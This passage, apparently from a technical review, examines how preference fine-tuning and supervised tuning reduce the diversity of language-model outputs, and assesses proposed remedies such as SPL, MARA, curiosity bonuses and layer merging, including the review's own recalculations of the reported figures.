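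Answers to questions on contested topics narrowed even more. On PRISM, a set of conversations that includes such questions, the Vendi score fell from 4.6 to 1.6 in both routes, again mostly during SFT. Karouzos and colleagues warned that their measures can't show which viewpoints disappeared. Sixteen similar answers might each describe several positions fairly, or they might all defend the same one.

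### Varied wording, similar meaning

The finished Think model's stories became more alike in meaning but more varied in wording. Embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Both can happen at once because paraphrases of one story may share hardly any phrases.

Paraphrase can explain why wording stays varied, but not why EAD more than tripled. The base model probably scored low because it repeated itself. EAD pools all 16 outputs, so a phrase repeated within one story lowers it, as does a phrase shared between stories. If each base-model story repeated its own 50-word paragraph ten times, only about a tenth of the five-word sequences would be distinct, and EAD for those sequences would be about 0.1, even if the 16 stories had nothing in common.

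Base models often fall into such loops at low temperatures. The temperature check fits this explanation, since the base model's EAD on stories was 0.36 under its recommended settings and 0.23 at a temperature of 0.6. If this is right, much of the rise in EAD reflects more coherent stories rather than a wider range of them. The win rates of over 97% would also be less impressive, because a story that repeats itself is easy to beat.

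From the base model to the finished models, EAD rose on ten tasks in both routes and fell on the same five: XSum, two sets of maths problems and two sets of coding problems. On those five tasks, the outputs became less varied in both wording and meaning.

These results seem to conflict with those of Kirk and colleagues, who found that RLHF halved EAD on Reddit summaries. One reason for the difference is that their SFT model had learned from human summaries and presumably did not get stuck in loops. But this doesn't fully explain it, because EAD also rose between SFT and DPO on 12 of the 15 tasks in the Instruct route.

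Length may explain some of the remaining difference. A 40-token summary has little room for repetition, so a low EAD for 16 such summaries means mainly that they share words with one another. Olmo 3's outputs were much longer, with stories averaging about 700 words across the 13 models, so repetition within each text affects the score far more. Karouzos and colleagues did not report lengths for each stage, so it is unclear whether changes in length affected EAD.

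NLI diversity changed less consistently. On stories it fell from 1.16 for the base model to 1.12 for Think and 1.02 for Instruct, so contradictions still slightly outweighed entailments. Contradictions between stories are harmless, since two stories can give the same character different fates. On PRISM, Think scored 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Think's answers may reflect a real range of opinions, or the model may be inconsistent.

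### Removed errors and real narrowing

A model that stops making mistakes will usually become less varied, because there are many ways to be wrong. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured embedding diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, both for all 16 outputs and for the correct ones alone. They treated the drop in diversity among correct answers as real narrowing and the rest of the loss as the removal of errors.

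| Task | What counts as correct | Share of the loss that is real narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | The reply obeys precise instructions | 83% |
| Three sets of maths problems | The final answer is right | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | The program passes its tests | 38% |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | The function passes its tests | Under 10% |

The 38% figure for MBPP doesn't match the averages in the paper's appendix. Between the base model and the finished Think model, diversity fell by 0.202 among all programs, from 0.291 to 0.089. Among correct programs it fell by 0.132, from 0.196 to 0.064. Real narrowing therefore accounts for about 65% of the loss, and the same calculation for Instruct gives 62%. The remaining share for Instruct is 38%, so the paper's text may have swapped the two shares.

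A comparison of program structure also suggests that much of the narrowing on MBPP was real. Karouzos and colleagues broke each correct program into its grammatical parts and measured the distance between two programs by how many parts they shared. The average distance between correct MBPP programs fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for Think and 0.69 for Instruct. On HumanEval it barely changed, at 0.59 for the base model, 0.53 for Think and 0.59 for Instruct.

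The HumanEval figure is uncertain for another reason. According to one table, the base model solved only 14% of the problems (23 of 164) in 16 attempts. Another table gives its accuracy as 18% per attempt, and the two figures can't both be right under the same scoring. If the first is correct, the base model's correct solutions come from a small group of problems, probably easy ones with few sensible solutions. The comparison would then understate how much variety training removed.

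In the Instruct route, DPO reduced diversity among correct answers on five of the six tasks, for example from 0.110 to 0.067 in algebra. Accuracy in algebra also fell, from 56% to 51%, so the model did not lose variety by making fewer mistakes. The fall in accuracy may depend on the scoring, since Ettinger and colleagues found that DPO raised the same model's score on a broader set of maths problems from 65% to 80%.

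On GSM8K, DPO increased diversity among correct answers from 0.098 to 0.137, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 0.074. A reward for the right answer is the same whichever correct method is used, and without a KL penalty nothing keeps the methods in their original proportions. A method that succeeds slightly more often, or was more common at the start, can gradually replace the others.

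Variety among correct answers is useful for voting, a common way to improve accuracy by sampling several answers and keeping the most frequent one. Voting works best when the samples make different mistakes. In algebra, one of the RL-Zero models and the Think model with its reasoning switched off were both about 49% accurate. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and voting over 16 samples raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

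### Switching off the reasoning

Olmo 3's Think models might give similar answers because they reason their way to the same conclusion each time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues began each output with an empty reasoning section, so the model had to answer without reasoning first. They reported that this did not restore variety on any task.

Their scores support this on 12 of the 15 tasks, where the finished Think model's embedding diversity changed by less than 0.06. Accuracy fell sharply on most of the checkable tasks, by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval.

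On summaries, however, diversity roughly doubled. The table shows the finished Think model with its reasoning on and off.

| Summaries | Diversity, on / off | Win rate, on / off |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.16 / 0.32 | 38% / 13% |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.09 / 0.22 | 98% / 50% |
| XSum | 0.09 / 0.17 | 96% / 74% |

Much of the regained variety may consist of poor summaries, because win rates fell as variety rose. The Think models had always been trained to reason first, so answering immediately was also unfamiliar to them. Switching off the reasoning is therefore not a practical way to get varied summaries of the same quality, but the claim that it never restores variety is too strong.

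For the other tasks, the results support the researchers' conclusion that the loss of variety comes from the model's weights and not from the act of reasoning. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Restoring selected layers of a tuned model to their values from before fine-tuning recovered some of its variety while keeping output quality high.

The conversation format may still reduce variety on its own. Chat models receive each message inside a template with markers that show who is speaking. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that these markers made answers to open-ended prompts more alike, even at high temperatures. The Olmo 3 experiment did not test this because the empty reasoning section removed the reasoning but left the template in place.

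## Counting only good answers: does variety still fall?

Some of the variety that Olmo 3 lost in training came from wrong answers, but its correct answers also became less varied on most of the checkable tasks. Stories and opinions have no answer key, so it is harder to tell which lost variants were worth keeping. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) found that, on open-ended requests from real users, the Llama 3 8B base model was 3.15 times as diverse as its chat version, while the chat version scored 5.95 times as high for quality. If most of the base model's replies are useless, it may offer a user less choice than its diversity score suggests.

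### Diversity among usable outputs

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) argued that diversity has little practical value without quality. They proposed measuring effective semantic diversity, which counts only differences between outputs that pass a quality test. They started with computer programs, because a machine can check both whether a program works and what it does.

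They took 108 programming problems and removed everything except the format of the input. One prompt describes up to 30 sets of four real numbers and asks for a function that accepts them, leaving the model free to decide what the function does. A program is valid if it returns a value for every test input without an error. Two valid programs have the same meaning if they return the same values on all the test inputs, however different the code looks. For K programs written in response to one prompt,

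effective diversity = (number of different behaviours among the valid programs) / K.

A second version looks at pairs, and gives the share of all pairs in which both programs are valid and behave differently.

An invented example shows how these measures can reverse a ranking. Three models each write 16 programs. Four of the base model's programs work, and each does something different. The tuned model writes 14 working programs, which share seven behaviours, with two programs for each. A third model has collapsed to two behaviours, with eight programs for each, though all 16 work. The plain score counts every broken program as different from all the others.

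| Measure | Base | Tuned | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working programs | 4 | 14 | 16 |
| Different behaviours among them | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Pairs that differ, all programs | 100% | 94% | 53% |
| Pairs that differ, working programs only | 100% | 92% | 53% |
| Effective diversity, by count | 25% | 44% | 13% |
| Effective diversity, by pairs | 5% | 70% | 53% |

The base model leads on plain diversity, even among working programs alone, but the tuned model leads on both effective measures because it produces more programs that work. The two effective measures disagree about the collapsed model. It has half as many behaviours as the base model, yet its score by pairs is more than ten times as high. A pair counts only if both programs work, so a low success rate hurts the base model twice. (The pair formula in the paper's main text also counts a working program and a broken one as different,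 which would give the base model 45%. The appendix excludes such pairs.)

The comparison also depends on the number of samples. If the base model kept producing new behaviours at the same rate, 64 samples would contain 16, while the tuned model might never produce more than its seven. Shypula and colleagues drew 32 programs per prompt and left open whether some models stop producing new programs sooner than others.

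### What the programs and stories showed

The experiment used the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 base models, each in a small (7 or 8 billion parameters) and a large (70 billion) size. Most of the fine-tuned models came from Tülu 2 and Tülu 3, two openly documented sets of models built on those bases. When the models wrote programs, every kind of fine-tuning raised effective diversity above the base model's. Preference-tuned models had higher effective diversity than SFT models, by 0.77 standard deviations, even though their embedding diversity was much lower.

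The preference-tuned models gained over the SFT models because a larger share of their programs worked. Among working programs alone, they repeated the same behaviour more often than the SFT models did, so preference fine-tuning did narrow the range of good programs. On their own, the DPO models showed no significant gain over SFT. Models also trained with reinforcement learning showed a large gain, but they all came from Tülu 3 and did no better than the DPO models. A stricter validity test, which accepted only lists of fewer than 1,000 integers, gave similar results.

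For stories, Shypula and colleagues took 100 prompts from a collection of writing exercises. GPT-4.1-mini gave each story a quality score q between 0 and 1 and each pair of stories a similarity score s. The researchers calculated each pair's effective diversity as q₁ × q₂ × (1 − s). They reported that preference-tuned models again scored higher than SFT models on this measure, by 1.54 standard deviations.

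The raw scores in the paper's appendix do not support that result. The table shows these scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over the three prompt formats for the models built on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model | Quality | Plain diversity | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.9 | 71.7 | 9.3 |
| Tülu 3, SFT | 57.2 | 58.6 | 19.4 |
| Tülu 3, DPO | 88.4 | 31.6 | 19.2 |
| Tülu 3, reinforcement learning after DPO | 89.1 | 28.2 | 18.8 |
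| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 28.6 | 51.0 | 4.0 |

In the Tülu models, effective diversity doubled with SFT and then stayed level. DPO cut plain diversity almost in half but raised quality just enough to offset the loss. The reported p-value for reinforcement learning against SFT is 0.008. With nine comparisons, a p-value that low requires at least eight to favour reinforcement learning, but only four do in the raw scores. Meta's chat models scored below their base models in all four cases. The 8-billion-parameter chat model also received a lower quality score than its base model, which is hard to believe of a finished chat model and may result from the prompt format.

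Whether DPO matches SFT also depends on the formula, which multiplies by quality twice. A rough calculation from the averages in the table gives DPO 0.25 and SFT 0.19 when quality is counted twice, but DPO 0.28 and SFT 0.34 when it is counted once. The concept of effective diversity doesn't determine which weighting is right.

The researchers also tried ten brainstorming prompts, where users would most obviously want many different ideas. When the researchers required a minimum level of both quality and difference, preference-tuned and SFT models scored about the same.

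### Several viewpoints in one answer

Per-input diversity compares whole outputs, so it misses variety inside a single output. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argued that much of the variety lost between outputs now appears within single outputs. A model has distributional pluralism if repeated samples express different views, and Overton pluralism if one answer presents a range of reasonable views.

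Researchers put two sets of questions to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model and its chat version. One set had 434 short yes-or-no questions on disputed topics, and the other had 50 open-ended questions, many of them requests for advice. The researchers drew five answers to each question and measured similarity as the share of word stems that two answers had in common. On the disputed topics, similarity rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the chat model, whose answers were about 11 times as long.

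GPT-4 then sorted the answers by whether they said yes, no, both or something else. Most of the base model's answers took one side. The chat model answered "both" much more often, and its answers were much more consistent from one sample to the next.

Suppose a question has four relevant considerations, and each base-model answer gives one of them at random. Five answers would cover about three considerations on average. A tuned model that lists all four every time covers more in a single answer, but its per-input diversity is close to zero because its answers all have the same content. The measure is correct, since asking again produces nothing new, but it doesn't show that the reader has less reason to ask again after a complete first answer.

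Lake and colleagues also checked whether the chat model had dropped useful material. GPT-4 rated how fully one chat answer covered the information in each base-model answer and, separately, how helpful each base-model answer was. The base-model answers with the most information missing from the chat answer were mostly unhelpful. They concluded that the chat model loses little high-quality information.

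This is good evidence that the loss of variety on such questions is partly harmless, but it has limits. Five samples at a temperature of 0.5 would rarely include an uncommon but worthwhile view. Longer answers also tend to share more words, so some of the rise in similarity may come from length. Tuned answers can also be similar without being comprehensive. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers on the disputed topics were less than a quarter as long as the Llama chat model's and scored much lower for depth, yet they were even more similar, at 0.45.

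The argument cannot explain most of the losses of variety measured on summaries, because a summary is too short to combine what 16 different summaries would say. The researchers deliberately left out summarising, rewriting and coding when they chose the open-ended questions.

### Controlling for length and entropy

Tuned models usually write more, and length distorts most diversity scores. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) set out to separate length from diversity. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on mathematics, coding, sentence completion and stories. For each task, they sampled 100 outputs for each of 100 prompts at a temperature of 1.

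They first measured total entropy, which adds up the model's uncertainty about every token of an output, including where it will stop. On stories, the branching factor fell by 48% to 75% after tuning. Total entropy still rose by 29% for Gemma and hardly changed for Qwen, though it fell by 64% for Llama. A model with fewer choices at each token can have as many possible stories as before if the stories are longer. But many of those stories may be rewordings of one plot, because entropy counts each different string of tokens separately.

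The researchers therefore also measured the average embedding distance D between outputs for the same prompt, and fitted a regression with this form:

log[D/(1 − D)] = … + 0.688R − 0.325F + 1.323RF.

Here R is the entropy per token, in standard deviations from its average, and F is 1 for a tuned model and 0 for a base model. The dots stand for terms that adjust for length, task, prompt and model family. At average entropy, R is 0 and the tuned model's score is 0.325 lower than the base model's. Its D/(1 − D) is therefore e^(−0.325), or about 0.72, times the base model's. If a base model had an embedding diversity of 0.30, the tuned model's would be about 0.24 at the same length and entropy.

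Fine-tuning therefore still has a negative effect on diversity of meaning after both controls. Cheng and colleagues place more emphasis on the last term, which makes the effect of entropy nearly three times as strong in tuned models (2.011 instead of 0.688). They interpret this as tuned models turning uncertainty about tokens into differences in meaning more efficiently.

A steeper slope also means diversity falls faster as entropy drops, and tuned models usually have low entropy. The predicted gap between tuned and base models is 0.325 at average entropy and about 1.65 at one standard deviation below it. The gap disappears only at about a quarter of a standard deviation above the average. Judging by their branching factors, the tuned models had below-average entropy in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task.

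The coefficient of −0.325 could underestimate the harm, because the study held entropy fixed and fine-tuning reduces variety partly by lowering entropy. It could also be an overestimate, because the study did not test quality and some of the base models' extra diversity probably came from outputs nobody would want. The study covers instruction tuning as a whole, so it does not show how much of the effect came from preference fine-tuning.

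### Similar meaning, different form

Embeddings capture only part of the similarity that readers see. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked people how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning and in form. The ratings of meaning had a correlation of 0.42 with embedding similarity and 0.61 with a measure that matched the answers sentence by sentence. The ratings of form depended mostly on features such as lists, headings and length, and had no significant correlation with embedding similarity. In one pair with an embedding similarity of 0.85, raters gave the answers 3 out of 5 for similarity of meaning and 1 out of 5 for similarity of form.

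Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 279 open-ended prompts, using 25 measures. To put the measures on one scale, they calculated

N = (D_random − D_between)/(D_random − D_within).

N measures how similar different models' answers to the same prompt are. It is 1 if they are as close, on average, as two answers from one model to that prompt, and 0 if they are no closer than answers picked at random from all models and prompts. N was 0.91 for embeddings, 0.34 for BLEU, which measures shared phrases, and about 0.1 for the way answers open and close. Different models gave similar content in different words, and each had its own typical greetings and sign-offs.

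This weakens the claim that all chat models are becoming the same, but answers from the same model did become more alike between 2024 and 2026 on 17 of the 25 measures, and less alike on only five. The researchers removed irrelevant and incomplete answers before measuring, so a drop in obvious failures does not explain the change. Model sizes and designs also changed over those years, so the trend cannot be attributed to preference fine-tuning alone.

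A second comparison followed Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 through their training stages. The average embedding distance between the two families' answers fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO. Their sentences and phrases also became more alike, but their use of headings and their opening and closing phrases had diverged further by the end of training. Preference fine-tuning can therefore make the answers of separate models more similar in content even as their formatting diverges. But the Allen Institute for AI developed both families, so overlapping training data may have contributed to the similarity.

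### Choosing a measure for a use

A quality threshold removes useless outputs from the count, but which model looks more varied can depend on where the threshold is set. Suppose a base model writes 16 stories, all with different plots, of which ten are readable, including three that are polished. A tuned model writes 16 polished stories that share four plots. If all readable stories count, the base model has ten plots and the tuned model has four. If only polished stories count, the base model has three and the tuned model still has four.

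For programs, Shypula and colleagues set a clear but low quality threshold, since a function that ignores its input and always returns zero would pass. For stories, they relied on GPT-4.1-mini, whose scores may favor the same kind of writing that preference fine-tuning encourages. A rough but original story could then score lower because it differs from a chat model's usual work, and effective diversity would partly measure agreement with the judge. Ratings from people who read stories for pleasure would be a better basis for the threshold, but the study has none.

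Someone who wants ten different stories to choose from needs ten good outputs that differ, so one fuller answer is no substitute. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) lists story and dialogue generation as tasks for which reduced diversity remains a problem. The best measure for this user is how many different stories among the ten meet their standards. The pair-based score is less suitable because a high success rate can hide how few alternatives there are, as the collapsed model showed.

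When a person asks once about a disputed question, it matters most that the answer covers the different views. If it does, low per-input diversity (little variety among answers to the same prompt) does little harm. Low diversity matters more when a thousand students ask the same model the same essay question, because they all receive nearly the same answer, even if it is excellent. The right measure in that case is diversity among acceptable answers, reported separately from quality so that a gain in one cannot hide a loss in the other.

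When a program can easily discard bad outputs, as in writing code or producing training data, a low success rate only adds computing time. The important measure is then how many different valid outputs the model produces as sampling continues, and a base model may overtake a tuned one given enough samples. To learn how training changed a model's outputs, researchers also need to measure diversity on its own, preferably both before and after removing the failures.

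## Changing the training objective to keep variety

If preference fine-tuning can improve quality only by reducing variety, any method that restores variety should make the outputs worse. Raising the sampling temperature already increases variety and lowers quality, without any training. To show that ordinary preference fine-tuning discards more variety than it needs to, a new method therefore has to produce better outputs than a higher temperature does at the same level of variety.

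### How the optimum treats a minority preference

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, asked what preference fine-tuning does when people disagree. Suppose a share p of raters prefers the first of two replies. A reward model that fits their votes scores the first reply ln(p/(1 − p)) higher than the second. Fine-tuning to the usual optimum then multiplies the first reply's starting odds over the second by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). With 80% support and β = 0.1, the factor is 4¹⁰, or about a million, so the reply that one rater in five prefers almost disappears.

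Slocum and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, which is confusing because removing the penalty would make the collapse worse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead argues that maximising average reward pushes the model towards collapse and that the KL penalty opposes this push. The two accounts agree if the problem is that β is too small, but a β large enough to preserve the raters' split would also keep the model close to its starting point and lose much of the gain in quality.

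### Separate weights for entropy and the starting model

Soft Preference Learning (SPL), the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, weights the two parts of the KL penalty separately, with α for entropy and β for probability under the starting model. For one prompt, the objective is

Σ π(y)r(y) + αH(π) + β Σ π(y) log π_ref(y),

where π_ref is the starting model. Writing out the entropy H(π) as −Σ π(y) log π(y) and taking out a factor of α gives

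α Σ π(y) [r(y)/α + (β/α) log π_ref(y) − log π(y)].

Let π*(y) = π_ref(y)^(β/α)·exp(r(y)/α)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The bracket equals log Z + log π*(y) − log π(y), so the objective is α log Z − α KL(π‖π*), which is highest when π equals π*. Setting α = β gives the standard optimum.

Suppose two replies have equal rewards, and the starting model gives them 70% and 30% of the time. The standard optimum keeps these shares. Setting α/β = 2 replaces each share with its square root, 0.837 and 0.548. Dividing these by their sum lowers the more common reply's share to about 60% and raises the rarer one's to about 40%.

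A larger α also weakens the effect of the reward. Suppose a poor reply is as likely as a good one before fine-tuning but scores 0.3 lower. At α = β = 0.05, the optimal model gives the good reply about 400 times as often as the poor one. Doubling α but not β reduces this to about 20 times. The method therefore spreads probability over bad replies as well as good ones, which inevitably causes some loss of quality.

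Like the standard objective, this one has a version that needs no reward model. It replaces the DPO loss with

−log σ(α log[π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)] − β log[π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]).

### Why ordinary temperature damages text

For the same β, the SPL optimum is the DPO optimum with every reply's probability raised to the power β/α and rescaled. The ratio α/β therefore acts as a temperature on whole replies, while ordinary temperature acts on one token at a time. At each step, thousands of possible tokens are unsuitable, and each is very improbable. Suppose 10,000 unsuitable tokens split a total probability of 0.1% equally, and one sensible token has the other 99.9%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.4 increases the unsuitable tokens' total probability to 9%. The chance of writing 50 tokens without choosing an unsuitable one then falls from 95% to under 1%.

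Slocum and colleagues point out that applying a temperature to whole replies keeps them in the same order of probability, so the best reply stays the most likely. This can't fully explain why the text stays readable, because nonsensical replies vastly outnumber sensible ones and flattening the distribution makes them more likely too. If each token were independent of the others, applying a temperature to whole replies would be the same as applying it to each token. The training data probably matter more, because the loss compares only replies in the preference dataset, which are mostly readable, so it does not directly push the model towards nonsense.

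### What SPL gained and cost

For the main test, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral chat model on Anthropic's dialogue preferences, with β = 0.1 and α between 0.1 and 1.1. They sampled 16 replies to each of 500 prompts and plotted three measures of quality against three of diversity. SPL gave better combinations of quality and diversity than DPO at temperatures from 1 to 1.5 in all nine plots. It did best in six of the nine when compared with DPO using sampling filters that discard improbable tokens, though quality still fell as α rose.

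The printed stories about a doctor show the difference in fluency. Both DPO stories name her Dr. Amelia and give her an ailing father. At a temperature of 1.4, one DPO story contains the non-word "felded" and breaks down into fragments of computer code. At α/β = 2, the SPL stories have different doctors and different relatives, and their sentences are mostly grammatical. But they are less coherent than the DPO stories. One mentions someone called Brenden without introducing him or making clear how he is related to anyone. An SPL answer about class and nationality attributes a muddled quotation to Frantz Fanon and then mentions a see-saw for no apparent reason. These are a few samples, and the study has no human ratings of fluency or coherence.

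A second experiment measured the trade-off on school maths problems from GSM8K, using a different Mistral model. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was right, and as hard if another Mistral model needed more than 64 attempts to solve it.

| Method | Easy, 1 attempt | Hard, 1 attempt | Hard, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 1 | 34.2% | 1.4% | 48.8% |
| DPO, temperature 1.1 | 26.4% | 1.2% | 54.1% |
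| SPL, α/β = 1.1 | 24.3% | 1.2% | 58.3% |
| DPO, temperature 1.2 | 15.6% | 0.6% | 21.7% |
| SPL, α/β = 1.2 | 21.9% | 0.9% | 43.1% |

Plain DPO is the best choice for generating a single answer. SPL's variety helped only when the model made many attempts at hard problems, and even then the advantage depended on how answers were sampled. When both models discarded improbable tokens, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems and SPL did best on the hardest problems from MATH, a more difficult set. SPL beats plain temperature sampling, but its lead over carefully chosen sampling settings is small.

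### A narrow target by design

GX-Chen and colleagues, in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the usual objective would produce little variety even with unlimited computing and perfect optimisation. At β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, if two answers are equally common before training, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the one with the higher reward about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. The optimum they derive for a KL penalty with an added entropy bonus is the same as SPL's, with α equal to β plus the weight of the bonus.

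Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes only the rewards of good answers. It takes every answer above a quality threshold and picks the one most probable under the starting model as an anchor, z. Each good answer y then receives the reward

r(z) + β log[π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)].

Substituting this into the standard optimum cancels π_ref(y) for good answers, so they all become equally likely, and the rest keep their usual weights. In the example with starting shares of 70% and 30%, the rarer answer needs a bonus of 0.05 × ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.04, to reach 50%. SPL at α/β = 2 raised it only to 40% and also made poor answers more likely.

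GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to pick 1 or 2 at random, with equal rewards for both. Under the ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. With MARA, many runs came close to an even split. The KL-penalised objective does not fully explain the collapse to one answer, because some runs settled on 2, which is the less common answer at that objective's optimum.

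The effect on chat was smaller. The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on real user requests and tested it on creative questions. The last column shows how many substantially different answers the model gave to a question.

| Method | Score from a separate reward model | EAD | Embedding diversity | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 4.0 |
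| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 4.0 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 3.9 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 4.1 |
| MARA, KL(π_ref‖π) as the penalty | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 4.6 |

MARA improved both quality and the number of different answers, so at least some of the trade-off was avoidable. But RLOO had hardly reduced the number of different answers, and MARA's increase from 3.9 to 4.6 is only about twice its standard error. MARA also did not restore any of the lost embedding diversity.

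The theory is consistent with summaries becoming less varied under both DPO and PPO. It does not explain why Olmo 3 lost variety during SFT, where there is no reward to exaggerate, or why a larger KL penalty failed to restore variety in LLaMA's Reddit summaries.

### Rewarding unfamiliar text

Another approach adds a bonus for novelty and leaves the KL penalty unchanged. Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a small extra network alongside the language model. After each token, the network predicts how the starting model will represent the text so far. A large error suggests an unfamiliar continuation, and the language model receives a bonus unless the token was its most probable choice. The network keeps learning, so the bonus for a phrase shrinks each time the model repeats it.

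The researchers compared this with ordinary RLHF on Reddit summaries and on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions. They sampled ten outputs for each of 2,000 prompts at a temperature of 1. On Reddit, diversity rose by an average of 18.3% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 14.4% for one with 3 billion. On UltraFeedback, the gains were 7.4% and 14.3%.

These averages combine three measures of wording with one of meaning. The table gives the scores for SFT, ordinary RLHF and RLHF with the curiosity bonus, in that order. The embedding figures are one minus the published similarities.

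| Task and model | EAD | Embedding diversity | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 1B | 0.83 / 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.45 / 0.30 / 0.32 | −0.31 / 1.14 / 1.17 |
| Reddit, 3B | 0.82 / 0.74 / 0.79 | 0.44 / 0.33 / 0.34 | 2.32 / 3.33 / 3.49 |
| UltraFeedback, 1B | 0.75 / 0.65 / 0.69 | 0.35 / 0.22 / 0.24 | −0.03 / 1.00 / 0.97 |
| UltraFeedback, 3B | 0.75 / 0.70 / 0.77 | 0.31 / 0.23 / 0.27 | 0.59 / 1.35 / 1.43 |

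On Reddit, the bonus recovered about half of the EAD that RLHF had removed but only about a tenth of the embedding diversity, so most of the gain came from wording similar summaries differently. On UltraFeedback, the 3-billion-parameter model regained about 40% of the lost embedding diversity. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their models generally remain less varied than SFT models.

Quality held up, although the reward model that scored it was also used in training. GPT-4, a more independent judge, scored the UltraFeedback models on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chat models. Both models scored higher with the bonus than without it (4.18 against 3.71 for the smaller model and 6.08 against 5.98 for the larger). The study did not measure fluency, and a bonus for unexpected tokens could encourage odd phrasing, but these scores make serious damage unlikely.

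With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on Reddit, increasing the bonus by applying it to every token left diversity about the same and lowered the reward-model score from 0.95 to 0.88. Raising β from 0.05 to 0.075 did increase diversity but lowered the reward somewhat, as the formula for the optimum predicts.

Rewarding difference directly worked less well. Sun and colleagues reimplemented an earlier method that rewards the model for outputs with low similarity scores. On the Reddit data, this method made each Llama model's summaries more similar to one another in meaning than ordinary RLHF did.

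### Combining layers from before and after tuning

An October 2026 study, *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, uses no further training. Its method combines the first i layers of a chat model with the remaining layers of its base model, without averaging any weights. The larger i is, the closer the merged model is to the chat model.

The researchers compared every possible split with temperatures from 0 to 2, using Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with about 7 billion parameters. They scored each trade-off curve by plotting every setting's diversity against its quality and drawing a rectangle from each point to a fixed corner. The corner's position on each axis is the lower of the two original models' scores. The total area the rectangles cover is called the hypervolume, and a larger hypervolume means better combinations of diversity and quality. These are the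 results for Llama 2, in thousandths.

| Task and kind of diversity | Merged models | Base model, varying temperature | Chat model, varying temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, wording | 43.8 | 11.9 | 16.0 |
| Translation, meaning | 17.6 | 7.1 | 7.7 |
| Summaries, wording | 26.0 | 2.2 | 9.6 |
| Summaries, meaning | 10.3 | 2.8 | 3.3 |

Merging did better by a wide margin in every row. Part of the margin may come from having 31 merged models but only 11 temperatures, since extra points can only enlarge the area. With temperature sampling, quality stayed fairly stable up to 1.0 and then dropped sharply.

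The Qwen results are harder to interpret because the chat model scored below its base model for quality, which left no gain for merging to preserve. The chat model probably scored low because the researchers gave it prompts without the conversation format it was trained on. The merged Qwen models' text was no more diverse in meaning than text from the base model sampled at different temperatures.

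The quality scores measured how closely outputs matched reference texts and, for translation, the source text as well. The study did not rate fluency. For stories and dialogue, where variety is most useful, it measured only diversity. Stories from 25 of the 31 merged Llama 2 models had more varied wording than stories from either original model. Some of that extra variety could be errors, because the base model's upper layers received input from layers they had not been trained with.

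### More supervised training

SFT can narrow a model's outputs, as it did with Olmo 3, but it can also widen them if the examples are varied enough. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, September 2026) used human answers as the target and measured how often two answers to the same question agree. The model's rate of agreement divided by the human rate is 1 when the model is as varied as people are, and 2 when it offers half as many effective choices as people do.

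One study trained four chat models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on answers to three large social surveys, using prompts that described a demographic group and asked for one option. Before this training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, where 1 is the human level. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four stayed within 10% of the human level on every survey. Smaller datasets could move a model further from it. On the US General Social Survey, one Qwen model's ratio rose from 0.99 to as high as 2.22 before recovering.

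A model could match the human rate of agreement while being divided over different options, so the researchers also compared the full distributions. At the start, 32% to 76% of the probability would have had to move to match the human answers, compared with 6% to 11% at the end.

A second experiment used Python programs that people had submitted to programming contests. Here the ratio compares the average structural similarity of the model's programs with that of accepted human programs. The table gives the median ratio and the share of programs that were valid Python, before and after training.

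| Model | Similarity ratio | Valid Python |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 1.04 / 0.97 | 95% / 91% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 1.64 / 0.97 | 99% / 92% |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | 0.74 / 0.92 | 43% / 67% |
| Qwen3.5, 4B | 0.84 / 1.00 | 14% / 90% |

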